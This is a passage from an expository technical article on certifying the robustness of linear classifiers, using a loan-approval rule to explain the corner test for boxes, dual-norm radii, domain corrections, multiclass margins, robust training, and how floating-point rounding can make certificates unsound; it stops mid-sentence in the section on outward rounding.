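# Certifying the robustness of linear classifiers with boxes inside the decision region

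## Linear decision rules and what a robustness certificate promises

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input by a fixed weight, adds the results, and compares the total with a threshold to choose a class. Credit scoring and spam filtering are familiar uses. A robustness certificate is a proof that one particular decision stays the same under every change of the input up to a stated size. A box is a convenient way to state that size, because it sets a lower and an upper bound for each feature. If every point of a box around an input receives the same class as the input, no change within the bounds alters the decision. The box's half-widths, which are the distances from the input to its walls, then show how far the features can change together without altering the decision. Researchers in robust optimisation, computational geometry, the formal explanation of classifiers and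 neural-network verification have worked with such boxes, mostly for their own purposes.

### The rule, its region and its margin

With two classes, the rule takes an input x with features x₁ to x_d and computes the score w·x + b = w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b. The weights w and the offset b are fixed numbers, and the sign of the score determines the class.

A small loan-approval rule will serve as the example throughout. It has three features, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the applicant's income, savings and existing debt. The weights are w = (3, 2, −1) and the offset is b = −1, so income and savings raise the score and debt lowers it. The bank approves the loan when the score is zero or above. One applicant has a decent income, almost no savings and a middling debt, x = (0.6, 0.05, 0.5), which gives

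3 · 0.6 + 2 · 0.05 − 1 · 0.5 − 1 = 0.4.

The score is positive and the bank approves.

The decision region of a class is the set of all inputs that receive that class. The optimisation literature would call it the feasible set of the decision rule. For two classes, it is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary, here the plane 3x₁ + 2x₂ − x₃ = 1. The input domain is a separate set, made up of all the values the features can take, and here every feature lies between 0 and 1. The applicant's savings are at 0.05 and cannot go below 0, so they can fall by at most 0.05, whatever the weights are.

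Rules with more than two classes keep one set of weights w_j and one offset b_j for each class j and pick the class with the largest score. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, work in this setting. An input receives class c when

(w_c − w_j)·x + (b_c − b_j) > 0 for every other class j.

Each of these inequalities describes a half-space, and the decision region is the set where all of them hold at once. The region is therefore a polyhedron, which has flat faces and may extend to infinity in some directions. If the bank had three outcomes (approve, refer to a clerk, refuse), the region for "approve" would have two faces, one for each alternative outcome.

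The margin m is the amount by which an input's score exceeds the threshold for its class. For the applicant, m = 0.4. The margin is in units of the score and is not a distance until it is divided by a suitable norm of the weights. If all the weights and the offset are multiplied by ten, every applicant gets the same decision as before, but this applicant's margin becomes 4. "Margin" can also mean a distance. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, note that the margin of a support vector machine, a common way of training linear classifiers, is traditionally the smallest distance from any training point to the boundary.

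### Small changes and how to measure them

The figures in a loan application are often slightly wrong because someone rounds the income, uses a week-old savings balance or mistypes the debt. People also alter a classifier's inputs deliberately. Hein and Andriushchenko trace the study of such manipulation to spam filtering, where a sender alters a message until the filter lets it through. The subject grew quickly after researchers found in 2013 that image classifiers with very good test results would change their answer after alterations that a person could hardly see. *Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) describes the following decade as a cat-and-mouse game between people who devise attacks and people who devise defences.

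Linear rules have the same weakness, and for them the cause is easy to see. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that many small changes can add up by all pushing the score in the same direction. With a thousand features of weight 1, increasing each by 0.001 raises the score by 1. Random errors do much less harm because they mostly cancel. Fawzi and colleagues show that a linear classifier's robustness to random noise exceeds its robustness to the worst possible change by a factor proportional to √d, where d is the number of features.

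They also construct a case in which a perfectly accurate linear classifier can be arbitrarily fragile. The inputs are square images of d pixels, with a vertical line in one class and a horizontal line in the other. Every pixel is also brighter by a small amount a in the vertical class and darker by a in the horizontal class. The classifier adds up all the pixels, divides by √d and subtracts 1. It classifies every image correctly, but its score depends only on overall brightness, so a change of Euclidean length √d · a is enough to bring any image to the boundary. With 25 pixels and a = 0.01, that length is 0.05, which means shifting each pixel by 0.01, while the line differs from its background by 1. No error-free linear classifier for this task has a larger average distance to the boundary, so better training would not help. It is easier to find a classifier that is perfectly robust but inaccurate,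 such as one that gives every input the same class.

To say that a change is small, one needs a measure of size. Write the change as δ, so that the altered input is x + δ. Suppose the applicant's income drops by 0.1, the savings drop by 0.05 to nothing, and the debt rises by 0.1. Then δ = (−0.1, −0.05, 0.1), and its size depends on the norm:

- The maximum norm is the largest change in any single feature, here 0.1.
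- The Euclidean norm is ordinary straight-line length, here √(0.01 + 0.0025 + 0.01) = 0.15.
- The sum norm adds up the absolute changes, here 0.25.

The inputs within distance r of x form a ball whose shape depends on the norm. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020) illustrates this in two dimensions, where the ball is a square for the maximum norm, a circle for the Euclidean norm and a diamond for the sum norm. In three dimensions the square becomes a cube, which is a box with the same half-width in every direction. The maximum norm of a change is never larger than its Euclidean norm, which is never larger than its sum norm. The cube of half-width r therefore contains the other two balls of radius r, so a proof that covers the cube also covers them.

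The choice of norm partly reflects what kind of change one expects. Hein and Andriushchenko observe that the smallest perturbation that changes the decision typically alters all features slightly in the maximum norm, but concentrates on a few features, or in the extreme case one, in the sum norm. In a loan application, the first pattern resembles clerical noise across many entries and the second a single mistyped figure. Instead of using a norm, one can also bound each feature separately, say income by 0.02 and savings by 0.05, which gives a box with unequal sides.

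Mangal and colleagues defend norm bounds but report the objection that these bounds are both too weak and too strong, because a real attacker need not stay within a small ball and hardly any attacker controls every feature. For example, a loan applicant can move money into a savings account the day before applying but cannot easily edit a credit register. They reply that robustness within a norm ball is a minimal requirement for models in security-critical use. That seems right, though by calling the requirement minimal they concede that meeting it may not be enough.

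### Attacks and certificates

An attack is a search for a small change to the input that alters the decision. The change above succeeds because it produces the input (0.5, 0, 0.6), whose score is 1.5 + 0 − 0.6 − 1 = −0.1, so the bank now refuses. This one example proves that the approval is fragile at size 0.1 in the maximum norm.

A failed attack proves much less. Suppose an analyst tests the same applicant by changing one feature at a time, each by at most 0.1 in the harmful direction. Lower income leaves a score of 0.1. Savings can fall only to 0, which leaves 0.3, and higher debt also leaves 0.3. All three attempts fail, so the analyst might report that the decision withstands changes of 0.1, but the three changes together overturn it. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) makes the general point that attacks can show the presence of harmful inputs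 but never their absence. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, list several defences that seemed to work until someone tried a stronger attack. Zhao adds that an attack may fail for reasons unrelated to the classifier's robustness, for example because the search is badly conditioned.

A certificate covers all the changes at once. Take changes of at most 0.05 in each feature. Income can then cost the applicant at most 0.15 points of score, savings 0.10 and debt 0.05. Together that is 0.30, which is less than the margin of 0.4, so the bank approves every application in that cube, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried. In general, a number r is a certified radius for the input x in a given norm if

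f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the input domain with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r,

where f(x) stands for the class that the rule assigns. This is the definition of local robustness in Mangal and colleagues. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, let x′ range over all real vectors instead, including ones outside any sensible domain. A radius that holds for all real vectors also holds within the domain, but it may be smaller than necessary, because it guards against applicants with negative savings.

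Attacks therefore give upper bounds on the true radius, and certificates give lower bounds. The successful attack shows that the applicant's radius in the maximum norm is below 0.1, and the certificate shows that it is at least 0.05.

A method for producing certificates is sound if it never claims robustness where there is none. Even a method that certifies nothing is sound, so one also wants a method to be exact, meaning that it is sound and returns the largest radius within which the decision is robust. Jin and colleagues express this with a second condition, completeness: for every radius larger than the one returned, some input within that radius receives another class. For methods that answer yes or no at a fixed radius, completeness means that whenever the answer is "no", some input in the ball changes the decision. Cohen and colleagues call methods without this property conservative,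 because they may decline to certify a decision that is robust. A "no" from a conservative method therefore does not establish whether the decision is robust.

Conventions differ on whether points exactly on the boundary are safe. The bank approves applicants who score exactly zero, so a cube around an approved applicant may touch the boundary plane and still lie inside the decision region. Fawzi and colleagues instead count a change that brings the score to exactly zero as flipping the decision. Both conventions give the same distance to the boundary.

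Linear classifiers are easy to certify. Cohen and colleagues call a two-class linear classifier "already certifiable", since the distance from an input to a flat boundary has a simple formula, and Hein and Andriushchenko find that their general lower bound is attained when the classifier is linear. For deep neural networks, the exact problem is NP-complete, and most practical methods give conservative answers. Even when the formula is sound, the program that implements it may not be. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports soundness errors in both the design and the implementation of earlier certifiers, and rounding in computer arithmetic can also make certificates for linear rules unsound.

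### Certified and correct

The definition of a certified radius compares f(x′) with f(x) and does not involve the true class of x. A certificate therefore guarantees only that the decision stays the same within the radius, so a wrong decision can also be certified. For example, an applicant with x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.1) has a score of 3.2 and is approved, and small errors in the figures will not come close to changing that decision. If the applicant defaults a year later, the approval was a mistake even though it was very robust.

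Authors differ on whether robustness should require the classifier to be correct. Fawzi and colleagues define robustness without reference to true labels, whereas Li and colleagues require every input in the ball to receive the true class, so a misclassified input can never get a certificate under their definition. If robustness is kept separate from correctness, a bank can compute a certificate on the day of the application, before anyone knows whether the borrower will repay. It could also pass any application without a certificate to a clerk. Mangal and colleagues describe the same arrangement for models that abstain when the check fails.

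Certified accuracy measures correctness and robustness together on a test set with known classes. At radius r, it is the share of test inputs that the classifier gets right and that have a certified radius of at least r. *A Multiclass Boosting Framework for Achieving Fast and Provable Adversarial Robustness* (2021) defines it as the probability that both conditions hold for an example drawn from the data distribution. Suppose the bank's rule is right about nine of ten past applicants, and seven of the ten decisions have a certificate at radius 0.05, including the one mistake. Ordinary accuracy is 90%. Six of the ten decisions are both correct and certified, so certified accuracy at 0.05 is 60%.

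Certified accuracy can only fall as r grows. The image classifiers of Cohen and colleagues, whose certificates hold with high probability, reached about 49% at a Euclidean radius of 0.5 and 12% at a radius of 3. The share of certified decisions that are correct can behave differently. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) reports both figures for several methods at a radius of 0.15 pixels. Certified accuracy was 95% for the method it proposes and 39% and 2% for two others, but nearly every certified prediction was correct for all of them, so the second figure alone would make the methods look equally good.

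For the applicant at (0.6, 0.05, 0.5), a cube of half-width 0.05 is safe and a cube of half-width 0.1 is not. We can also consider cubes of intermediate size, and boxes that allow more change in one feature and less in another. Which boxes around this input stay inside the decision region, and what can we conclude about the decision from their size?

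## Testing whether a box lies inside the decision region

A box around an applicant in the loan example has eight corners, and a box with d features has 2^d. Computing the score at one corner is enough to test whether the whole box lies inside the decision region. Each feature adds its own term to the score independently of the others, so the lowest score in the box comes from picking the worst value of each feature separately. That value is the box's lower bound for the feature if the weight is positive and the upper bound if the weight is negative. For an approved applicant, the worst corner therefore has the lowest income, the lowest savings and the highest debt that the box allows.

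### The corner test

Suppose the box extends by e_i from the input in both directions along feature i. Going to the worst value of that feature costs |w_i|e_i points of score, and the costs of the features add up. The lowest score in the box is the margin m minus this total, so for an approved applicant the box lies inside the decision region exactly when

|w₁|e₁ + |w₂|e₂ + … + |w_d|e_d ≤ m.

If the inequality holds, the bank approves the worst corner and therefore the whole box, because every other point scores at least as high. If it fails, the bank refuses the worst corner, which is then a counterexample. The test is therefore exact. For a refused applicant, the same reasoning works with the directions reversed, except that the total must be strictly below m, because the bank approves applicants who score exactly zero.

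The analyst who changed one feature at a time by 0.1 had already collected all the numbers needed for this test. The three changes lowered the score by 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, for a total of 0.5, which exceeds the margin of 0.4.

For a cube, every e_i equals the same number r, and the largest r that passes the test is

r = m / (|w₁| + … + |w_d|).

The applicant's margin is 0.4 and the absolute weights add up to 6, which gives a radius of r = 0.4/6 = 0.067. This lies between the 0.05 that the earlier certificate covered and the 0.1 at which the attack succeeded. Rescaling the weights and the offset changes the margin but not the radius.

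Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, prove this formula for a linear classifier that works on compressed features. Their classifier multiplies the input by a matrix W and then applies weights u to the result, so the sum uses the entries of Wᵀu, which are the effective weights on the original features. Their one-line proof shows that if no feature changes by more than ε, the score changes by at most ε times the sum of the absolute weights. This proves only that the radius is sound. The radius is also exact because moving to the worst corner changes the score by exactly this bound.

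The test involves only one wall per feature. The opposite walls can be as far away as we like, since a higher income, higher savings or a lower debt only raises the score. A large box can therefore offer no protection against harmful changes. For example, the box with income from 0.6 to 1, savings from 0.05 to 1 and debt from 0 to 0.5 lies inside the decision region and fills 19% of the input domain. But our applicant is at its worst corner, so any harmful change to a feature moves the application out of the box.

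### Values that the features cannot take

The worst corner of the cube with half-width 0.067 is (0.533, −0.017, 0.567). Its score is zero, but its savings value is negative, so it lies outside the domain. The radius of 0.067 is therefore exact over all real inputs, but within the domain the decision stays the same for a somewhat larger radius.

Let room_i be the distance from the input to the edge of the domain in the harmful direction of feature i. Our applicant's income can fall by 0.6, the savings can fall by 0.05 and the debt can rise by 0.5. A change of size r in the maximum norm can then move feature i by at most r or room_i, whichever is smaller. The exact radius within the domain is the r that solves

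|w₁| min(r, room₁) + … + |w_d| min(r, room_d) = m.

The left-hand side rises in straight segments, and its slope drops each time a feature reaches the edge of the domain. For the applicant, all three features can move until r = 0.05. The slope up to that point is 6, so the left-hand side reaches 0.3. Savings are then at zero, and only income and debt can still get worse, with a combined slope of 3 + 1 = 4. The remaining margin of 0.1 is used up after r increases by another 0.1/4 = 0.025, to 0.075. The worst input at this radius, (0.525, 0, 0.575), also scores exactly zero, and this time it is an application that somebody could submit.

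The general procedure is the same. It sorts the features by their room, starts with the sum of the absolute weights as the slope, subtracts each feature's absolute weight when its room runs out, and stops when the worst-case drop in the score reaches the margin. Sorting d features takes on the order of d log d steps and the rest takes a single pass, so the procedure is practical for rules with many thousands of features.

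The correction matters most when many features already sit at their harmful edge. Such a feature has no room to move in the harmful direction, so it drops out of the sum. For an applicant with no savings and the same margin of 0.4, the radius is 0.4/4 = 0.1, which is 50% larger than the uncorrected 0.067. Images often have many completely black or white pixels, and a black pixel cannot get any darker. One can also set the room to zero for a feature that nobody can alter.

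The equation has no solution if moving every feature to its harmful edge lowers the score by less than m in total. In that case, no change within the domain can alter the decision. For a two-class rule, this happens either for all inputs of a class or for none, because they share the same worst point. For the bank's approvals, that point is zero income, zero savings and full debt, which scores −2, so a large enough change can overturn any approval. With an offset of 1.5 instead of −1, the same point would score 0.5 and the bank would approve everyone.

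Hein and Andriushchenko reach the same equation by looking for the smallest change that turns one class into another while every feature stays between 0 and 1. For a general classifier, they replace the scores with a linear approximation around the input, so the solution is only a candidate attack, and they then search for a point where the decision changes. For a linear classifier, the approximation equals the classifier, so the solution is the smallest such change and its size is the exact radius. They solve the problem for the maximum, Euclidean and sum norms, each in O(d log d) steps.

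Earlier attacks ignored the domain at first and then clipped the result back into it. In the example, clipping the corner (0.533, −0.017, 0.567) gives (0.533, 0, 0.567), which scores 0.033, so the bank still approves and the attack fails. The smallest change that reaches the boundary without leaving the domain has size 0.075.

Hein and Andriushchenko's general lower bound, which applies to any differentiable classifier, divides the difference between two scores by the largest gradient in a ball around the input. To account for the domain, they suggest considering only the part of the ball inside it. A linear rule has the same gradient everywhere, so this restriction would leave the bound at 0.067. Getting 0.075 requires solving the constrained problem. In their method for the maximum norm, the last line of the printed algorithm swaps the two directions and would strengthen the original class,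 so implementations should follow the proof instead.

### More than two classes

With several classes, a box lies inside the decision region when it is on the right side of the face for every rival class. The corner test works for each rival separately if one uses the difference between the two classes' weights. For an input x of class c, let m_j be the amount by which the score of c exceeds the score of rival j. The cube radius is the smallest of the numbers

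m_j / (sum of the absolute entries of w_c − w_j)

over all rivals j. This is the form that Hein and Andriushchenko's general lower bound takes for linear classifiers. Steunou and colleagues give the corresponding test for their compressed features.

Suppose the bank now computes three scores and chooses the outcome with the highest:

| Outcome | Weights (income, savings, debt) | Offset | Applicant's score |
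|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | (4, 3, 0) | −1 | 1.55 |
| Refer to a clerk | (3, 3, 0) | −0.6 | 1.35 |
| Refuse | (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 1.15 |

The difference between "approve" and "refuse" is the original two-class rule, with weights (3, 2, −1) and offset −1. The margin over "refuse" is 0.4, and the radius for that rival is again 0.067. "Refer" has the second-highest score, only 0.2 below "approve", but the weights of the two classes differ by (1, 0, 0), so its radius is 0.2/1 = 0.2. The region for "refuse" is therefore closer than the region for "refer", even though "refer" has the closer score, and a program that checks only the runner-up would report a radius three times too large.

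The domain correction must also be computed separately for each rival, since a change that helps one rival may hurt another. In this example, the radius within the domain is 0.075 for "refuse" and 0.2 for "refer", so the decision as a whole has a radius of 0.075.

Bounding each score separately is sound, but it certifies a smaller cube. Within a cube of half-width r, the "approve" score falls by at most (4 + 3 + 0)r = 7r, and the "refuse" score rises by at most (1 + 1 + 1)r = 3r. The decision is safe if the lowest possible "approve" score still exceeds the highest possible "refuse" score, which certifies a half-width of only 0.4/(7 + 3) = 0.04 instead of 0.067. The half-width is smaller because "approve" is lowest when income and savings are low, while "refuse" is highest when they are high, so no single applicant can produce both extremes.

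The loss can be arbitrarily large. Adding (10, 10, 10) to the weights of every class leaves all decisions unchanged, because it adds the same amount to every score. The weight differences and the exact radius also stay the same. However, the separate bounds must now allow for score changes of up to 37r and 33r, so they certify a radius of only 0.4/70 ≈ 0.006. The same kind of loss occurs when one propagates intervals through the layers of a neural network and compares the output intervals.

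### Other norms

The corner test is about boxes, but the same argument gives the exact radius in any norm. The question is always how far a change of size r can lower the score. For a given norm, the dual norm of the weights is the largest value that w·δ can take when the change δ has size at most 1. A change of size r can therefore lower the score by at most r times the dual norm, and some change lowers it by exactly that much. The exact radius is

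r = m / (dual norm of w).

Zhao describes this radius as a normalised margin.

The dual of the maximum norm is the sum norm because, as the corner test showed, the worst change moves every feature by the full r. The Euclidean norm is its own dual. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is at most the product of the lengths of w and δ, with equality when δ points in the same direction as w. Under the sum norm, the changes to the features can total at most r in absolute value. The attacker does best by putting the whole change into the feature with the largest absolute weight, so the dual is the maximum norm.

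For the applicant, this gives:

| Size of the change | Dual norm of (3, 2, −1) | Radius for all real inputs | Radius within the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum norm | 6 | 0.067 | 0.075 |
| Euclidean norm | √14 = 3.74 | 0.1069 | 0.1072 |
| Sum norm | 3 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The domain hardly matters for the Euclidean norm, because the worst change is mostly in income, which can change a lot without leaving the domain. It doesn't matter at all for the sum norm, because the worst change only lowers income, by 0.133.

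A cube certificate also covers the Euclidean ball of the same radius, but it can greatly understate the Euclidean radius. If we ignore the domain, the true Euclidean radius equals the cube radius times the sum norm of the weights divided by their Euclidean norm. This factor is 1 if only one weight is nonzero, and √d if all the weights have the same absolute value. For the loan rule it is 6/3.74 = 1.6, close to the maximum of √3 = 1.73. For an image of 28 by 28 pixels, it can be as large as 28. The classifier from Fawzi and colleagues that adds up all the pixels has equal weights, so its factor is the maximum. With 25 pixels, its Euclidean radius is five times its cube radius.

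This also explains why sparse weights help against changes that affect every feature. Among weight vectors of the same Euclidean length, those concentrated on a few features have a smaller sum norm, and so a larger cube radius for a given margin. Steunou and colleagues use this to argue for a sparse version of principal component analysis, a standard method of compressing data. In the sparse version, each compressed feature depends on only a few of the original ones. In their experiments, a small neural network lost accuracy more slowly under strong attacks when it used the sparse features than when it used the ordinary ones. The theory does not guarantee this outcome even for linear classifiers, because making the matrix sparser lowers an upper limit on the sum norm but also changes the margin.

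Someone may know the certified radii in two norms but not the weights, for instance when a vendor publishes only the certificates. *Provable robustness against all adversarial $l_p$-perturbations for $p\geq 1$* (2019) derives what a maximum-norm and a sum-norm certificate together imply for the norms in between. The applicant's cube of half-width 0.067 guarantees a Euclidean radius of 0.067, and the sum-norm ball of radius 0.133 guarantees 0.133/√3 = 0.077. The largest Euclidean ball inside the union of the two shapes has a radius of 0.082. The decision region of a linear rule is convex, so it also contains every straight line between a point of the cube and a point of the sum-norm ball. The largest Euclidean ball in this bigger shape has a radius of 0.094, which closes most of the gap to the true value of 0.107 without using the weights.

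### Whether the exact formula makes boxes superfluous

For deep networks, the exact radius is too hard to compute, so researchers use shapes that are easier to handle, such as boxes. This reason does not apply to a linear rule, because one division gives the exact radius. That formula is enough if the weights are known and the question concerns one decision and one norm.

The radius is less useful when the features have separate tolerances. Suppose the bank trusts the income figure to within 0.02, the savings to within 0.05 and the debt to within 0.1. The largest of these errors, 0.1, exceeds the applicant's radius of 0.075, so the radius cannot confirm the decision. The corner test can confirm it, because the three errors lower the score by at most 0.06, 0.10 and 0.10, and their total of 0.26 is well below the margin. If the tolerances are known, dividing each feature by its tolerance turns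 the box into a cube, and a radius in the rescaled units gives the same result as the corner test. If they are not known, the formula does not determine how to divide the margin among the features, and many different boxes fit.

A box can also be useful to someone who does not have the weights. Every application with an income of at least 0.55 and a debt of at most 0.65 scores at least 3 · 0.55 − 0.65 − 1 = 0, whatever the savings are. A clerk can check these two limits and explain them to the applicant. The same rule works for every applicant, whereas a radius applies only to a single input. However, the rule leaves out many people whom the bank would approve, such as someone with an income of 0.5 and ample savings. Knowing the exact radius does not establish whether a set of boxes can cover enough of the decision region to be practical.

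### Training for a larger radius

So far the weights have been fixed. One can also choose them with the radius in mind. Support vector machines learn from past cases by minimising the hinge loss. Let y be +1 for a past borrower who repaid and −1 for one who defaulted. The hinge loss of that case is

max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b)),

which is zero if the score is on the correct side by at least 1 and grows in proportion to any shortfall. Now suppose that every feature may change by up to r before the rule sees it. The corner test gives the largest possible loss directly, since the worst change lowers y(w·x + b) by r times the sum of the absolute weights:

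max(0, 1 − y(w·x + b) + r(|w₁| + … + |w_d|)).

The new term is inside the maximum, so the loss is still zero for a case with a large enough margin. If our applicant repaid the loan, the ordinary loss is 0.6, and the worst-case loss for r = 0.05 is 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9. Any case with a worst-case loss below 1 has a margin of more than r times the sum of the weights, so the rule classifies it correctly with a certified radius above r. Training on this loss therefore directly encourages the rule to classify cases with certified robustness.

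The minimisation is a linear programme, so fast and reliable solvers exist for it. One replaces each |w_i| by a new variable t_i, requires that w_i lie between −t_i and t_i, and adds one variable for the loss of each case. Bertolace, Gatsis and Margellos (2024), in *Robust optimization for adversarial learning with finite sample complexity guarantees*, also train linear classifiers by linear programming, without generating attacks during training. For linear rules with bounded inputs and weights, they find that the number of examples needed for robust training grows as (1/ε²) log(2/δ), where ε is the desired accuracy and 1 − δ the confidence. The number needed for ordinary training grows at the same rate and differs only in the constants.

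Training against the worst disturbance comes from robust optimisation, the study of decisions that must hold for every value of some uncertain data. The best-known result about linear classifiers in this field is in *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009). It concerns a different model from the formula above, although people often cite it for that formula. In the formula's model, every training example can suffer its own worst disturbance at the same time. Xu and colleagues attribute this model to earlier work and consider it too pessimistic. They call it "box-type", but the box is a product over examples, and the set of disturbances for a single example can also be a ball.

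In Xu and colleagues' own model, the disturbances of all the examples together have a total size of at most c. A disturbance of size s can raise the loss of one example by at most s times the dual norm of the weights, so the total loss rises by at most c times that norm. If no linear rule separates the two classes perfectly, some example is always misclassified and already has a positive loss, and an adversary can achieve the full increase by applying the entire disturbance to it. The worst-case loss is therefore the ordinary total loss plus a penalty of c times the dual norm of the weights, added once rather than for each example. This is the objective of a regularised support vector machine, which penalises large weights to avoid overfitting. If each of 1,000 examples could instead move by c independently, the total disturbance could reach 1,000c, and they point out that the penalty could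 then be up to 1,000 times as large.

They have a good case when the disturbances are ordinary noise, which rarely disturbs every example in its worst direction at once. They cite an observation that, under such noise, regularised classifiers often outperform classifiers trained for the pessimistic model. For certificates, though, the per-example model seems right, since a certificate has to hold for each input regardless of the others. A penalty outside the loss encourages small weights and so tends to increase the radius, but it does not target a particular radius at any given input.

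Later work supports the link between robustness and regularisation for linear rules. *An uncertainty model for positive-valued parameters with application to robust optimization* (2026) trains a support vector machine against uncertain data, without the regularisation penalty. Increasing the uncertainty changes test accuracy in much the same way as strengthening the usual penalty. Xu and colleagues also claimed that, for classifiers that are linear only after a transformation of the inputs, robustness carries over from the transformed inputs to the original ones. Forghani and Sadoghi (2013) offer a counterexample to this theorem in *Comment on "Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines"*.

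Xu and colleagues also give a reason to treat features differently during training. Practitioners often rescale their data so that all the features vary by similar amounts, and this tends to improve results. In terms of robustness, rescaling amounts to assuming that some features are noisier than others. The corner test can include this assumption by replacing r times the sum of the absolute weights with the sum of |w_i|e_i, where e_i is the noise bound for feature i.

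With several classes, the radius depends on the differences between the classes' weights, so it makes sense to penalise those differences. Hein and Andriushchenko propose a penalty on the squared differences between the gradients of the class scores. For a linear rule, the gradients are the weights, and the penalty is an average of the squared Euclidean lengths of w_j − w_k over all pairs of classes. Adding the same vector to the weights of every class changes neither this penalty nor the decisions, but it can change the usual penalty on the weights themselves.

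Fawzi and colleagues prove that the average distance from the inputs to the boundary has an upper limit for any linear classifier with a low error rate. This limit depends on how far apart the means of the two classes are. If the means are close together, every accurate linear classifier is fragile, however it is trained.

Finding the best linear rule is hard when the training data do not follow any linear rule exactly. Recent theoretical work on this problem uses "robust" in two senses. In *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025) protect training against an adversary who corrupts some of the examples and labels. Their result does not cover changes to the inputs of a finished classifier.

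Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, do study such changes, measured in the Euclidean norm. They assume that the inputs follow a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the normal distribution, scaled so that the inputs vary equally in every direction. A half-space is then robust for most inputs, because the share of inputs within distance r of its boundary is at most proportional to r. The fastest known learning methods, however, return a rule based on a polynomial, which can have a large share of inputs near its boundary even when r is tiny. Lange and Vasilyan add constraints during training and smooth the result afterwards. The error of their rule exceeds that of the best half-space by at most a constant times ε, and the share of inputs within r of its boundary is at most a constant times (r + ε). The running time is roughly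 d to the power 1/ε², about the same as for the methods without robustness, which is impractical unless ε is fairly large.

The smoothed rule is not a half-space either, so the corner test does not apply to it. Lange and Vasilyan describe a separate verifier that rejects every input whose decision could change if the input moved a distance of r or less. In total, it rejects a share of inputs proportional to r + ε. The version that uses no randomness depends on the unproven assumption that random choices never make efficient algorithms fundamentally more powerful.

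## Rounding errors in computed radii

Over the real numbers, dividing the margin by the sum of the absolute weights gives the exact cube radius. Computers usually calculate in floating point, which rounds the result of almost every operation to a fixed number of significant digits, about 16 decimal digits in double precision and about 7 in single precision. A program that computes a radius can therefore introduce errors when it calculates the score, adds up the weights and divides. The classifier also rounds whenever it scores an application, so its decisions can differ from those of the same rule computed without rounding. Because an exact radius reaches all the way to the boundary, even a tiny error in the wrong direction makes the certificate unsound.

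For example, our applicant's radius of 0.067 is 0.0666… rounded up. At 0.067, the worst corner scores −0.002, so the bank refuses. Rounding down to 0.066 would have been safe.

### How rounding changes a decision

Suppose the bank's computer keeps only two significant digits, and someone applies with an income of 0.5, savings of 0.02 and a debt of 0.53. The four terms of the score are 1.5, 0.04, −0.53 and −1. Their exact sum is 0.01, so the bank should approve. If the computer adds them from left to right, it rounds the first sum, 1.54, to 1.5, which loses the savings term. The next sums are 0.97 and −0.03, so the bank refuses. If the computer instead adds the offset straight after the income term, the partial sums are 0.5, 0.54 and 0.01. These all fit in two digits, so the bank approves.

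Real formats keep more digits, but their results depend on the order of operations in the same way, as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World*. The order can change without anyone editing the program. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network results despite rounding, lists the scheduling of parallel sums among the reasons deployed systems do not always reproduce their own results.

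Rounding in the classifier can make a certificate fail even if the certificate itself contains no rounding error. An application at (0.6, 0.12, 0.43) has an exact score of 0.61 and an exact radius of 0.61/6 = 0.102. The application in the previous example differs from this one by 0.1 in each feature, so the certificate covers it. In exact arithmetic the rule approves both, but the two-digit computer, adding from left to right, approves this one and refuses the previous one. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, therefore treats rounding in the certifier and rounding in the classifier as separate problems, and they need separate repairs.

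### Counterexamples inside computed radii

Jin and colleagues searched for inputs that lie within the computed Euclidean radius but receive a different class. Computing the distance to such an input can also introduce rounding error, so they counted successes in two ways. The lenient count used the distance computed in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, which may be too short. The strict count used an upper bound on the true distance, so every success it included is a genuine violation.

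They first tested 10,000 random linear classifiers for each number of features tested, up to 100. As the number of features grew, the success rate levelled off at around 50% on the lenient count and 5% on the strict one. They attribute the 50% to rounding, which makes the computed radius too large about half the time and too small the other half.

They then trained 45 support vector machines on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, one for each pair of digits. On the lenient count, 44 of the 45 had violations, and the worst had them for 23% of its test images. On the strict count, only 11 had any, and the highest rate was 0.16%. Many of the violations on the lenient count may therefore depend on rounding in the measured distance.

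For neural networks, they used only the lenient count. They found a change that altered the decision, then checked whether a verifier would certify the decision at that same distance, which a sound verifier should never do. On an ordinarily trained network, a verifier based on mixed-integer programming (optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers) wrongly certified 1,531 of 9,671 images (16%). On a much smaller network, a prominent verifier called β-CROWN wrongly certified 53 of 2,078 images (2.6%). They also attacked the randomised certificates of Cohen and colleagues, which hold only with high probability. These attacks succeeded on up to 21% of images when the test used 100 random samples per image, and on up to 5% when it used 10,000.

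The violations were usually tiny. For one MNIST image, with pixel values between 0 and 255, the computed radius was 333.6087764918925 and the harmful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. But Jin and colleagues constructed a linear classifier whose computed radius was wrong by about 1,000. Its inputs and offset are all 3.3 billion and its weights are 3.3 billionths, so the radius exceeds 10¹⁶ and the error is less than one part in a trillion.

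Subtracting a small constant from every radius is not a sound fix in general, because the rounding error depends on the number of operations and the size of the values. In the constructed example, subtracting 0.1 would not help. Subtracting a fixed percentage does not work either, because the margin can be a small difference between large terms. When the two-digit computer gets −0.03 instead of 0.01, its error is four times the true margin.

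### Rounding outwards

Jin and colleagues propose interval arithmetic with outward rounding as a repair. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound. After each operation, it rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so the true result always lies between them. A sound radius for the rule on paper is then

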